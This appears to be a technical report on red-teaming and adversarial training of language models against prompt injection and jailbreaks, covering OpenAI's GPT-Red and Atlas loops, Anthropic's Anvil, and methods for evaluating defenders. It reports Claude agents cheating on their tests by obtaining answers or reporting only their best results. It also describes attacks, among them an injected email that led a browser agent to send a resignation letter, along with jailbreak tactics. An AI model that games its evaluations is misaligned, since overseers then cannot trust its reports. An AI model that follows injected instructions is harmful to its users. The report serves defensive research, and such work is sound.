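According to the announcement, only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a persistent attacker can make many attempts, and attacks succeeded much more often in other tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6's failure rate | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% | Higher |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in the competition scenarios | Below 4% | Higher for each older model tested |
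| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | 11% to just under 50% | Higher |
| Direct injections that imitate the defender's own reasoning | 4.1% | 94.8% for GPT-5.1 |
| Human-written attacks from the competition | 0% | Higher |

The first two rows are rates per attempt. The indirect rate matters more for an agent that reads email and web pages, and it could be up to 80 times the direct rate. OpenAI measured the indirect rate without the monitors and other safeguards in its products, so attacks on those products should succeed less often.

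The third row reports the hardest test. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked on a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area, such as web browsing, and left the whole area of agentic coding out of the injection training. Some of the remaining failures come from mistakes in the labels or the grading, so even a perfect defender might not reach zero. Still, GPT-5.6 appears to have remained vulnerable to a good share of the strongest attacks its developers already had.

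OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark as the company's best production model from four months earlier. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't name the earlier model or give either failure rate. A sixfold drop could be from 0.6% to 0.1% or from 60% to 10%, and a 10% failure rate would still be a serious problem.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of GPT-Red, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many ways and Wallace and colleagues don't report results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The large improvement on imitated reasoning probably comes largely from training on those attacks, because an early version of GPT-Red discovered that kind of attack and GPT-5.1 had almost no resistance to it. For the other rows, general improvements in the model may explain more of the gain.

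### What OpenAI leaves out

OpenAI says that the added robustness left the model's normal capabilities unaffected and that it checked for over-refusal with tasks designed to detect it, but it gives no scores for either. This matters because in several of the smaller loops, some of the defenders' gain in safety came with worse handling of harmless requests or ordinary conversation. The indirect-injection rewards should discourage this, since the defender has to finish its task, but nobody outside the company can tell how well they worked without figures.

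OpenAI also doesn't say how much computing GPT-Red used. It only compares the amount with that of its other large training runs, for which it gives no figures, so readers can't calculate how much computing it took to lower the attack success rate by one percentage point. It doesn't give the number of training steps or scenarios either. Another team can copy the design but can't predict how much of the benefit it would get at a hundredth of the scale.

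Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than on other attacks. Almost all the results above are for prompt injections, so they provide little evidence about whether GPT-5.6 resists jailbreaks any better.

### When a new attack triggers retraining

OpenAI was already running a related loop in 2025 for ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. In OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the discovery of a new class of attack sets off a series of fixes:

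1. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning looks for injections that work on the browser agent. It can send drafts to a simulator, which returns the agent's actions and its full private reasoning.
2. When the attacker finds a new class of successful injections, OpenAI trains an updated agent, giving priority to attacks that the current agent fails to resist.
3. Developers also study the record of each attack for weaknesses outside the model. They may change the monitoring, the safety instructions that the agent receives or other safeguards in the product.
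4. OpenAI releases the new agent and safeguards to users. If it sees outsiders using a new technique, it can imitate the technique and start the process again.

One attack planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its hidden instruction and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. Some of the attacker's other injections led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. Rewards suit this search because the attacker may not learn whether it succeeded until the end of a long task.

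OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which gives it an advantage over outsiders, who can't. For example, if the agent noticed an injection and decided to ignore it, the attacker can read why and revise the injection. OpenAI hopes this will help it find weaknesses before criminals do.

In December 2025, OpenAI released a retrained agent and stronger safeguards to all Atlas users in response to a new class of injections found in this way. It published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so the case is better evidence of how to organise a response than of how well the response works. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online fraud, will probably never be fully solved, which is a good reason to have protections outside the model too. The agent asks the user to confirm some important actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. This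 can prevent harm even when the model has followed an injected instruction.

### Anvil's attacks on Claude's safeguards

Anthropic's Anvil runs many Claude sessions in parallel, and each adapts its attacks to the target's replies. Researchers can suggest starting tactics, such as spreading a request over several messages. The target is a Claude model together with its classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous exchanges. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's announcement, does not mention training the attacker's weights.

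Anthropic first compared Anvil with participants in a paid search for biological jailbreaks. Over more than seven weeks and 430 hours, the human testers found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions and weaker ones for three more. Anvil attacked the same eight questions behind three generations of classifiers, for 24 combinations. It found a more severe jailbreak than the human testers in 23 of them and tied in the other, usually within one or two days.

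The human testers used a wider range of tactics, though. Claude sorted samples of both sides' attacks into 54 tactics, of which humans used 48 and Anvil 36, with 30 in common. Anvil did better on average with 21 of the shared tactics, and the tactics only it used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for those only humans used. Anvil was therefore better at carrying out attacks but missed a third of the tactics, so training only on its attacks would leave those out.

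In a cybersecurity test, the target model had to carry out an attack in a simulated environment without setting off its classifiers. Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations of task and model, in 0.5 to 3.5 hours each. Outside experts tried 22 of the combinations and reported 11 successes, but only two met Anthropic's rule that the protected model must do all the work itself. In the other nine, a less protected model had helped write or run the attack.

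Anthropic also uses Anvil to improve the classifiers that stop Claude from revealing its hidden reasoning. Anvil found the first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200. Anthropic then used Anvil to compare successive versions of the classifiers. A full test took about a day, so Anthropic built a shorter one from 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a tactic that had already worked. The shorter test took three hours and ranked the versions in the same order.

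| Measure | Earlier safeguards | Later safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the classifiers missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed for half of its sessions to succeed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed for half of its sessions to succeed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

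Anvil, which can change its approach, needed only about three times as many requests to get past the new classifiers, even though they look almost 80 times better in the first row. The figures from real traffic are especially useful because they show that outsiders also had less success, although Anthropic had changed other safeguards in the same period and doesn't attribute the whole improvement to Anvil.

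Developers can replace the classifier in this loop without changing the production model's weights, which is an advantage over retraining the model. But the loop does not train the model itself to resist attacks that get past the classifier.

### Agents that design the defender's training

In a different kind of loop at Anthropic, Claude designs the training instead of the attacks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks. An agent searches the literature, proposes a training method and data, trains the target model, tests it on public benchmarks and tries again. Earlier that year, in *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had used an agent in a similar way to reduce several failures, including one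 kind of jailbreak.

The measure of success is how much of the distance to a perfect score the training covers:

share of safety gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score across the ten problems. Raising a score from 60% to 90%, for example, closes 75% of the gap. On deception, the agents averaged 85%, compared with 20% for six human researchers. The humans had up to eight hours but couldn't test and revise their methods, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Much of Claude's lead may come from those extra attempts.

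Anthropic also tried the method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained without most of its usual alignment training. In 60 hours, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic hasn't tested whether the improvement would last through the long reinforcement learning on other tasks that a production model goes through.

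No attacker here adapts to the defender, so the target can overfit to the benchmarks. Anthropic guarded against this by testing the best methods on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on Petri, a program that simulates difficult conversations. The improvements carried over to both. Another program read every proposed method before it ran, and Anthropic rejected methods that damaged certain general abilities.

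The agents could exploit their tests much as an attacker or defender can exploit a judge. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 runs (2.4%). Claude was already known to cheat in such work by obtaining the test answers or reporting only its best results. The agents' ideas could also be narrow. For example, 98% of their proposals for reducing flattery used the same published technique.

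### Is it worth training the attacker?

Only the two OpenAI loops clearly train an attacker's weights.

| System | Who writes the attacks? | Does the attacker's training change its weights? | What does the developer improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | A trained version of GPT-5.5 | Yes | The weights of GPT-5.6 |
| Atlas loop | A trained OpenAI model | Yes | The browser agent's weights and the safeguards around it |
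| Anvil | Claude with tools and suggested tactics | No training described | Mainly classifiers |
| Automated alignment researchers | Nobody; fixed benchmarks supply the tests | There is no attacker | The target model's weights |

Google has also published research on defending Gemini from indirect injections. Wallace and colleagues count its 2025 paper among earlier studies that either prompted an attacker or trained one for narrow goals in few settings.

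A team with access to a capable model can get strong results without training it. Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anthropic's previous best system completed 75 with a similar budget. The older system could go back to an earlier point in a conversation but couldn't probe the classifiers' scores or explore complicated tactics, so much of the gain probably came from better tools. GPT-5.5 also improved greatly when it could test its drafts.

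Training an attacker becomes more valuable when the easy attacks run out. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same tools and asked them to steal data from a coding agent in ten held-out scenarios, with three runs for each attacker. Both made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then got stuck while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the pattern suggests giving a prompted model good tools first and training an attacker only when that model stops finding new weaknesses.

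A prompted attacker is also limited by the model behind it. Anvil generally succeeds more often with a stronger Claude, and it needs a version without the usual safeguards. When Anthropic left the safeguards on, they blocked 97% of Anvil's sessions, 85% of them at the first request. A team outside the major laboratories may therefore have to train a smaller open model as its attacker, even if prompting a stronger model would work better.

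## Checking that the defender has improved

By the end of training, the defender usually stops nearly every attack it meets in the loop, but this is weak evidence that it has improved. The attacker may have become weaker, perhaps by settling on one trick that the defender now recognises. The defender may have learned to write harmful replies that the judge misses, or it may refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

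A weak attacker is fairly easy to detect. Suppose attacks succeed 40% of the time early in training and 5% at the end. The team can run the final attacker against the defender from before training. If those attacks succeed only 8% of the time, the attacker is weak, and the 5% is little evidence that the defender has improved.

A less safe defender can earn higher training rewards. Paulus and colleagues ran AdvGame with a small judge and a larger one, and the models earned higher rewards from the small one. They took this as a sign that the models were exploiting the small judge's weaknesses. Scoring replies one at a time also produced better-looking reward curves than comparing them, but led to a less safe defender.

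The evidence therefore has to come from outside the loop. A sound test has seven steps:

1. Freeze the candidate and write down the limits it must meet.
2. Test it on scenarios and kinds of attack held out from training.
3. Train a fresh attacker against it, with a stated budget.
4. Score the results with judges that took no part in training.
5. Measure over-refusal and general ability.
6. Ask people to attack it.
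7. Repeat the training with other random seeds.

Step 5 is cheap, so a team may want to run a quick version of it first and reject a candidate that over-refuses before paying for an attacker.

### Freezing the candidate

The candidate consists of the model's weights, the system prompt, the tools, any classifiers around the model and the settings for generating text. If the team changes any of these after a test, the old result may no longer apply.

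Liu and colleagues ran Self-RedTeam's safety tests at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely token every time. This makes a test repeatable but can hide occasional failures. Suppose that at an ordinary temperature, a defender answers some prompt safely 90% of the time and harmfully 10%. At temperature 0 it may give the safe answer on every test, but a user who asks ten times at the ordinary temperature has a 65% chance of at least one harmful answer.

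Liu and colleagues also cut each reply to 512 tokens before passing it to the classifier, so harmful text after that point wouldn't count. A team about to release a model should test it with the settings its users will have, sample several replies to each prompt and judge each reply in full.

The limits need to be in writing before the final tests begin. Otherwise it's tempting to decide afterwards that a small rise in refusals doesn't matter.

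### Holding out whole kinds of attack

New examples of a familiar attack test only some of the skills a defender needs. The team should also keep at least one whole tactic, such as role-play, out of training and save it for the final test.

A team that tests its defender on only one set of attacks can badly overestimate how much the defender has improved. In AdvGame, training cut the Llama defender's rate of harmful answers from 58.6% to 6.4% on WildJailbreak's disguised requests, but only from 49.3% to 42.0% on DAN's role-play jailbreaks.

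Benchmarks can also overlap with the training data. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both take their seed prompts from WildJailbreak's plain requests and are then tested on its disguised ones. The disguises are new, but they come from the same collection. Paulus and colleagues also used a sample of the disguised requests to track progress during training. If a team uses such a sample to choose settings or a stopping point, later scores on that collection will look a little too good. It's safer to take the final scenarios from a different source and search the training data for near copies.

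### Training a fresh attacker

Even a carefully chosen fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses in the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues (2025), who found that adaptive attackers defeat defences that pass fixed tests.

The team should therefore train a new attacker against the frozen candidate. It could use the settings from AdvGRPO's early attacker training, which allow about 6,400 attempts. The new attacker should start from an ordinary model, because the loop's own attacker may use only the tricks that this defender has learned to stop.

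A result such as "the attacker succeeded in 12% of scenarios" means little unless it is reported with the attacker's size, number of training steps, total attempts and number of tries at each final scenario. The report of the result should also state what the attacker can see, since access to the defender's private reasoning or token probabilities makes successful attacks much easier to find.

Two comparisons make the result easier to interpret:

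- The team trains a second attacker, with the same budget, against the original defender. If that one also fails, the budget is too small to test anything.
- The team plots the success rate against the number of attempts. If the rate is still climbing when the budget runs out, a more patient attacker would do better.

Ready-made adaptive attacks cost less than training an attacker's weights, and they still respond to the particular defender. Liu and colleagues tried several on Self-RedTeam, and the results for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model varied widely. In PAIR, one model writes a jailbreak, reads the reply and revises its prompt, often succeeding in fewer than 20 tries. Self-play reduced PAIR's success rate from 30.5% to 18.5%. X-Teaming spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages, and self-play reduced its success rate only from 88% to 80%.

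Self-RedTeam's attacker sends one message per exchange, so its defender had no practice against attacks that span several messages. Measuring success per request may also hide some improvement, because Liu and colleagues gave X-Teaming ten plans for each harmful request. If one working plan is enough and the plans are independent, a fall from 88% to 80% per request corresponds to a fall from about 19% to 15% per plan, which is a larger proportional change. An attacker with ten plans still succeeds on 80% of requests.

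The X-Teaming test covered only 50 requests, so the drop is from 44 successful attacks to 40. Even in the most favourable case, where four attacks stopped working after training and no new ones succeeded, a split that uneven would happen by chance 12.5% of the time. The test is therefore not good evidence that the defender improved against X-Teaming.

Paulus and colleagues ran a wider set of adaptive attacks on the same Qwen model. TAP resembles PAIR but explores several revisions at once. GCG needs the defender's weights and usually produces unreadable text. The last row gives results for AdvGame's own attacker, with ten prompts per request.

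| Attack | Untrained | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

AdvGame did far better than Self-RedTeam against attacks in ordinary language, the kind Paulus and colleagues set out to stop. The two were about equal against GCG. The AdvGame defender gave harmful answers to only 4.7% of HarmBench's fixed jailbreaks, so GCG succeeded against it more than five times as often as that test would suggest. The last row is weaker evidence than the others because AdvGame's defender trained against that attacker.

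### Using other judges

During training, the defender has thousands of chances to learn what the judge misses, so the final scores should come from a different judge. Paulus and colleagues trained their Qwen defender with a Qwen judge and used GPT-4o to judge the final safety tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge in training, then scored each benchmark with its recommended classifier.

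The new judge will make mistakes too, and they matter more as real failures become rare. If people label a random sample of replies, the team can estimate how often the judge catches harmful replies (its detection rate) and how often it flags safe ones (its false-alarm rate). It can then correct the measured rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

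Suppose a judge catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If it flags 5% of all replies, about 3.8% are actually harmful. If it flags 2.1%, only about 0.1% are harmful, and almost every flag is a false alarm. A small error in the assumed false-alarm rate would then make the corrected estimate unreliable. People should instead read every flagged reply, along with a random sample of the others to look for harmful replies the judge missed.

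### Measuring over-refusal and general ability

One benchmark of harmless requests isn't enough, because a defender can over-refuse one kind of harmless request but not another. AdvGame's Llama defender answered 88.0% of XSTest's harmless requests, up from 84.4% for the original model. But it answered only 69.9% of WildJailbreak's, down from 98.8%. Paulus and colleagues explain that XSTest measures how a model reacts to alarming words, while WildJailbreak measures how it reacts to harmless requests built like jailbreaks. They suspect that the Llama attacker wasn't good enough at writing harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, so the defender had too little practice with them.

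General ability also needs several tests. Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with latent adversarial training, a defence that disturbs a model's internal calculations, rather than its input, during training. The defender trained this way gave no harmful answers on DAN and scored a respectable 67.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On BBH, a set of reasoning problems, it scored 15.4%, while two other defences scored about 67% and 68%. The low score might come from badly formatted answers rather than lost reasoning ability, but either is a good reason not to release the model yet.

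For an agent, the most direct measure is the share of ordinary tasks it completes. The team should measure this with and without an attack, because an agent that abandons its task whenever it detects an injection is safe but easy to disrupt.

### Bringing in human testers

People still find attacks that automated systems miss, as they did in Anthropic's comparison with Anvil.

Companies can hire testers or enter their models in public contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes an October 2026 competition in indirect prompt injection with $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan, the startup that runs it, also holds private tests with vetted people who sign confidentiality agreements. These tests suit a model that isn't public yet.

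In Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, some open models failed within minutes. Models from companies that had invested more in safeguards took many hours to break, but skilled testers could usually do it within about a day. When nearly every model fails eventually, the time to the first successful attack is more informative than whether any attack succeeded.

Testers may also go a long time without a successful attack because they aren't skilled enough. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The team should therefore have the same testers attack both the original defender and the new one, in random order and without being told which is which.

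### Repeating the training

A single good defender may be a lucky one, because results vary from seed to seed.

If the team claims that a method works, it should report the average over at least three seeds and the result of every run. If it wants to release one model, it can choose the best run, but it has to choose on development data and then test the chosen model on new data. With the 5.4-point standard deviation from AdvGRPO's ablation, the best of three equally good runs will look about 4.6 points better on WildJailbreak than their average through luck alone.

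### Comparing three published defenders

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO all trained defenders from the same public model, Qwen2.5-7B. Their results are still hard to compare because the three evaluations give different scores even for the untrained model, so the table keeps each evaluation separate. The first four result columns give the share of harmful answers, and the last two give the share of harmless requests the model answered. WildGuardTest is a set of test prompts that accompanies the WildGuard classifier.

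| Evaluation | Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak, harmless | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam's | Untrained | 27.8% | 86.4% | 39.0% | 30.3% | 99.2% | 94.8% |
| Self-RedTeam's | Self-RedTeam | 16.1% | 48.9% | 22.2% | 17.9% | 97.9% | 96.0% |
| AdvGame's | Untrained | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% | 100.0% | 82.4% |
| AdvGame's | Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
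| AdvGame's | AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO's | Untrained | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO's | AdvGRPO, 7-billion attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO's | AdvGRPO, 14-billion attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't retest the other two defenders, but compared their own results with figures copied from AdvGame's evaluation. Nearly all of AdvGRPO's apparent 14-point lead over AdvGame on XSTest, which measures over-refusal, comes from differences in how the two teams measured. AdvGRPO's defender scored 95.6% and AdvGame's scored 81.2%, but the untrained model had scored 95.6% in AdvGRPO's evaluation and 82.4% in AdvGame's. Training therefore left AdvGRPO's score unchanged and lowered AdvGame's by only 1.2 points.

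The safety scores also need to be compared with the untrained model's scores in the same evaluation. On WildJailbreak, AdvGame's defender gave 12% as many harmful answers as the untrained model. The figure is 37% for AdvGRPO with the smaller attacker, 25% with the larger one, and 57% to 59% for Self-RedTeam. AdvGame also had the largest proportional reduction on the other three safety benchmarks. Its score on WildJailbreak's harmless requests fell by 5.6 points, compared with 3.6 and 10.4 points for AdvGRPO.

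These proportions are only a rough correction. HarmBench, for example, contains both plain requests and ready-made jailbreaks, and the untrained model's 18.8% in AdvGRPO's evaluation is closer to what the other teams found for the plain requests. If Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different part of the benchmark, the HarmBench columns don't measure the same thing. AdvGame is probably the safest of the three defenders, but confirming that would require running all three through the same evaluation.

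### Why Self-RedTeam has different scores on DAN

Self-RedTeam's rate of harmful answers on DAN is 22.2% in its own evaluation, 36.3% in AdvGame's and 36.6% in the comparison by Bullwinkel and colleagues. The difference between the last two looks like a copying error, since their other three safety figures match exactly. The gap between 22.2% and 36.3% is harder to explain.

Paulus and colleagues judged replies differently, using GPT-4o to assess whether a reply was harmful rather than whether it was a refusal. This could change the scores, but the untrained model's DAN score differs by only 2.7 points between the two evaluations, while the trained model's differs by 14.1. The choice of model version doesn't explain the gap either, because they tested a version supplied by Self-RedTeam's developers, and the self-play versions in the original evaluation scored between 5.8% and 22.2%.

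The proportional reductions offer a better clue:

| Benchmark | Reduction in Self-RedTeam's evaluation | Reduction in AdvGame's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 42% | 47% |
| WildJailbreak | 43% | 41% |
| WildGuardTest | 41% | 43% |
| DAN | 43% | 0% |

The two evaluations agree closely on every benchmark except DAN, where AdvGame's evaluation gives Self-RedTeam and the untrained model exactly the same score, 36.3%. The simplest explanation is that someone entered the untrained model's score twice. A reduction like those on the other benchmarks would have given Self-RedTeam about 21%. A real failure on DAN is still possible, perhaps because the defender ran without the instruction to reason privately, but omitting it should have affected the other benchmarks too. Running the published model on DAN again would settle the question.

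The discrepancy changes which method ranks higher on DAN, where lower scores are better. Bullwinkel and colleagues report 25.7% for AdvGRPO's defender trained with the smaller attacker and 36.6% for Self-RedTeam. But the Self-RedTeam paper reports 22.2% for its own defender, which would put it ahead, and the two papers' scores for the untrained model are almost identical.

### What a test with no failures can prove

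A defender that survives 1,000 attacks may still have a failure rate above zero. If each attack has the same chance p of working, and the attacks are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Attacks, all unsuccessful | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
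| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |

The same rule works for time. If human testers find no successful attacks in 40 hours, the average rate could still be as high as one every 13 hours, assuming successes come at a steady rate.

Even a very low rate matters when attackers can keep trying. At the 0.05% per attempt that OpenAI reported for GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is:

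1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1,000 ≈ 39%

Over 10,000 attempts it rises to more than 99%.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, so the 39% is only a guide. One reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks work 5% of the time in one scenario out of every 100 and never in the rest. The average rate is still 0.05%, but an attacker with 1,000 attempts per scenario would succeed in only 1% of scenarios, not 39%. If the attacker doesn't learn between attempts, uneven scenarios always make the share of scenarios where it succeeds lower than the formula gives.

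An attacker who reads each reply, however, can improve the next attempt and may do much better than 39%. After one success, the attacker can also reuse that attack on other users, perhaps with a success rate close to 100%. The average success rate from a test doesn't measure these effects, so a test with an adaptive attacker should report the share of scenarios broken after a stated number of attempts.

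Dependence also weakens the upper bound. Suppose a team makes 1,000 attempts by running 20 similar attacks in each of 50 scenarios. A standard correction estimates how many independent attempts these are worth:

effective number = attempts ÷ [1 + (attempts per scenario − 1) × correlation]

If the correlation between results in the same scenario is 0.3, the 1,000 attempts provide about as much information as 149 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 2%. The team can't measure the correlation from a test with no successes, so they would have to estimate it from an earlier, weaker defender. It's usually better to spend the budget on more scenarios than on more attempts at each one.

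### A candidate that failed on new questions

An experiment from November 2026 shows why the final test needs data that nobody has used to choose the candidate. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave an AI agent, GPT 6.1 Sol, 12 hours to repair a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B whose refusals had been removed. The agent wrote examples of good behaviour, used them for supervised fine-tuning, tested the result and tried again. Each attempt started with a new LoRA adapter, so the agent could carry over lessons but not trained weights.

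The agent could test its candidates any number of times on 338 development questions. Skye and Eam kept another 337 questions for a single test of the final choice. Both sets mixed harmful and harmless questions from XSTest and StrongREJECT (a set of harmful requests). Another OpenAI model graded each result three times.

The main score combined five measures of safety and usefulness. Skye and Eam also set limits that a high score couldn't override. One of these ruled out any candidate that refused harmless questions more than five percentage points more often than the starting model. The agent chose its 53rd candidate, C53, which met the limits on the development questions. On the held-out questions, the results were:

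| Measure | Official Gemma | Refusals removed | C53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 79.52 | 45.51 | 93.30 |
| Gradings that found harmful help | 26 of 663 | 470 of 663 | 1 of 663 |
| Gradings that found a needless refusal | 8 of 348 | 0 of 348 | 25 of 348 |

C53 had the best combined score by far and almost never gave harmful help. But it refused 7.2% of harmless questions, compared with 0% for the starting model, so it exceeded the five-point limit.

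Selection probably explains part of the difference between the two sets. Suppose a candidate's true refusal rate is 7%. On 116 harmless questions, it has about a 17% chance of scoring below 5% by luck. If an agent tries ten such candidates with independent results, there is an 85% chance that at least one will pass. The agent then chooses among those that passed, so it is more likely to choose a lucky one. Real candidates are tested on the same questions, so their results are less independent than in this example, but repeated testing also lets the agent fit its training examples to those questions.

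The final test was small too. Because the model graded each question three times, the 348 gradings cover only 116 harmless questions, and the 663 cover 221 harmful ones. If we treat the questions as the independent units, C53's refusal rate has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so its true rate could be below 5%. With 1,000 harmless questions, the standard error would be 0.8 points. Rejecting C53 is still the right decision, because it failed a limit that was fixed in advance.

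The safety result needs similar care. One harmful answer among 221 questions is compatible with a true harmful-answer rate of up to about 2.1%. Nobody trained an attacker against C53. The held-out questions also came from the same two benchmarks as the development questions, so they tested new examples but not new kinds of request. Skye and Eam recommend adding unfamiliar kinds of scenario and human review.

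A team in this position can go back to training, but it shouldn't test the adjusted candidate on the same 337 questions. Once the team uses those results to guide a change, the questions become development data, and the next candidate needs a new final test set.

### Acceptance checklist

The numbers below are examples for a team whose defender has to resist attacks much better than the original model. Each team should set its own numbers before the final tests.

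| Check | Accept the candidate only if |
|---|---|
| Frozen candidate | The weights, system prompt, tools, safeguards and generation settings match those planned for release |
| Written limits | The team recorded every limit before it saw any final result |
| Held-out data | No final scenario influenced training or the choice of candidate, and at least one whole kind of attack is new |
| Held-out attacks | Harmful answers fall by at least half on every kind of attack, by more than chance could explain |
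| Fresh attacker | After 6,400 attempts, it breaks less than half as many scenarios as an equal attacker breaks with the original defender, and its success has stopped rising |
| Past attackers | No saved attacker does better against the candidate than against the previous version |
| Judges | Two judges from outside the training both find an improvement, and people have read every flagged reply and at least 300 others |
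| Over-refusal | Refusals rise by less than five points, even at the upper end of the 95% interval, on both alarming words and jailbreak-like requests |
| General ability | Scores for knowledge, reasoning and conversation fall by no more than two points each, and an agent completes as many ordinary tasks as before |
| Human testers | The same people need at least twice as long to break the candidate as the original |
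| Seeds | At least three training runs show the improvement, and the team reports all of them |
| Rare failures | Any claim of "no successes" comes with the number of scenarios, the attempts at each and the upper bound |
| After a failed check | The team returns to training and prepares new final scenarios before testing again |
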